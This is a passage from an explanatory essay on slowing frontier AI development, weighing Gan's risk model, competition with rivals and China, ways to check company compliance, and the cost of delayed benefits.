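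Other people's estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. Someone who thinks full speed carries a 10 percent risk, but keeps Gan's cap and his productivity figure, needs to reduce the risk only about fourfold, which by the same arithmetic takes about six months instead of 17. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how long to slow down, even if they accept the rest of the model.

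The monthly cap also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the risk stayed at 5 percent a month for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plans do much better only because the risk stays far below the cap until near the end. A cap on total risk would be a clearer commitment.

The model is most useful for comparing kinds of rules. If the government fixes how a lab may use its computing power, it knows roughly how late each milestone will be, but not how safe the result is. If it caps the risk, the delay depends on how fast safety research goes. In Gan's simulation, the cap delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Amodei's preferred rule, no training without matching safeguards, works like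 the cap. It guarantees safety better than a rule on computing power, but a government that adopts it can't say when training will resume, and may abandon it once a rival gets close.

### Rivals

The main argument against slowing down alone is that rivals would keep going. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One LessWrong commenter argued that if a careful company has an 80 percent chance of building advanced AI safely and its rivals have only 60 percent, the careful company makes things worse by dropping out.

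But this is an argument against stopping entirely, and a company with a lead can still slow down and give up part of it. The leads are short, though. Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart from each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, though it thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would use up all of that lead or more.

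Gan's calculation depends heavily on the length of the lab's lead. With a lead of six months instead of twelve, the lab would have 24 months in total, and safety research would have to be at least 72 percent as productive as he assumes. With a two-year lead, 41 percent would be enough.

American companies could keep their positions relative to each other if a law slowed all of them equally. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An American law would not slow Chinese developers, but Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips, which would slow them and give American companies more room to slow down. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But he thinks Anthropic's current idea of careful development is badly inadequate, and that Anthropic encourages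 others to race by racing to stay in front. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would be much too short. The AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

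Amodei rejects a pause, and in his essay he says little about an international deal beyond welcoming an incident hotline between the United States and China. The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take, and neither side has strong evidence for its estimate. If it takes a year or two, export controls and a domestic law might provide enough time. If it takes ten years, they can't, and under Amodei's plan companies would build superintelligence before they knew how to control it.

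### Whether companies would use the time

A slowdown achieves nothing if safety work stands still, and Gan shows that it can do harm. In his model, part of the danger comes from having a risky AI system in use and grows with time. If safety research produced no knowledge, limits on computing power for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a lag on the models used for research would raise it by about 17.

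The timing of a pause also matters. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. Under his basic assumptions, a year's pause works best at the beginning, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones, the best time to begin is month 9. This is similar to Amodei's reason for rejecting a slowdown in 2023 and wanting one now.

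The AI Futures Project warns that companies might use chips that accumulated during a pause to race ahead once an agreement to pause ended. A lab can reduce this risk somewhat by using its chips for safety research or to serve customers instead of leaving them idle, but it will still have them when the pause ends.

The reply is stronger for measures with known lead times. A company that spends a slowdown installing shielding and isolated networks gets the full benefit of every month, whatever happens in alignment research. Anthropic gave security as one of its two main reasons for delaying pretraining. A company can also report progress on buildings and equipment far more convincingly than on alignment. For research, it can at least publish, before the delay begins, what it intends to find out.

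### Checking that companies comply

Pacing rules differ in what must be monitored and how hard that is. A pause is the easiest to check, because large training runs need huge numbers of chips and inspectors can tell training from serving customers. A waiting period requires evaluators to see which model the company's researchers are using. A minimum share for safety research is harder to enforce, because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability, and the company has an incentive to label it safety. A cap on risk is the hardest, because assessors must estimate a danger that nobody can measure.

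Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They could catch a company that quietly continued training or used a model before its waiting period ended. They could do much less about a company that honestly overestimated its safeguards. The company also controls how much of their reports the public sees, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic showed. A law could give evaluators the right to report violations directly to a regulator.

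The supervision would work only in countries that allow it. An agreement with China would need checks that don't depend on companies on either side inviting evaluators in. Amodei considers verification one of the main difficulties of global coordination.

### Delayed benefits

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it does. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A year's delay would harm people in the same position. Gan's figures for lost services, between 4 and 13 percent over five years, don't include deaths, and the losses are concentrated in the early years. Under the plan that loses 13 percent, customers get nothing for the first 30 months, which no commercial company would accept voluntarily. Even under the plan with the smallest loss, customers lose about half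 of the value of the first two years.

Most of that loss comes from shutting down services to give safety research every chip. A milder slowdown would leave existing models in use. Anthropic's current customers lost nothing when it delayed pretraining, and hospitals and laboratories can keep finding new uses for today's models during a delay. Progress wouldn't have to become very slow either. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, so at half its current speed it would still advance at about the pace of early 2025.
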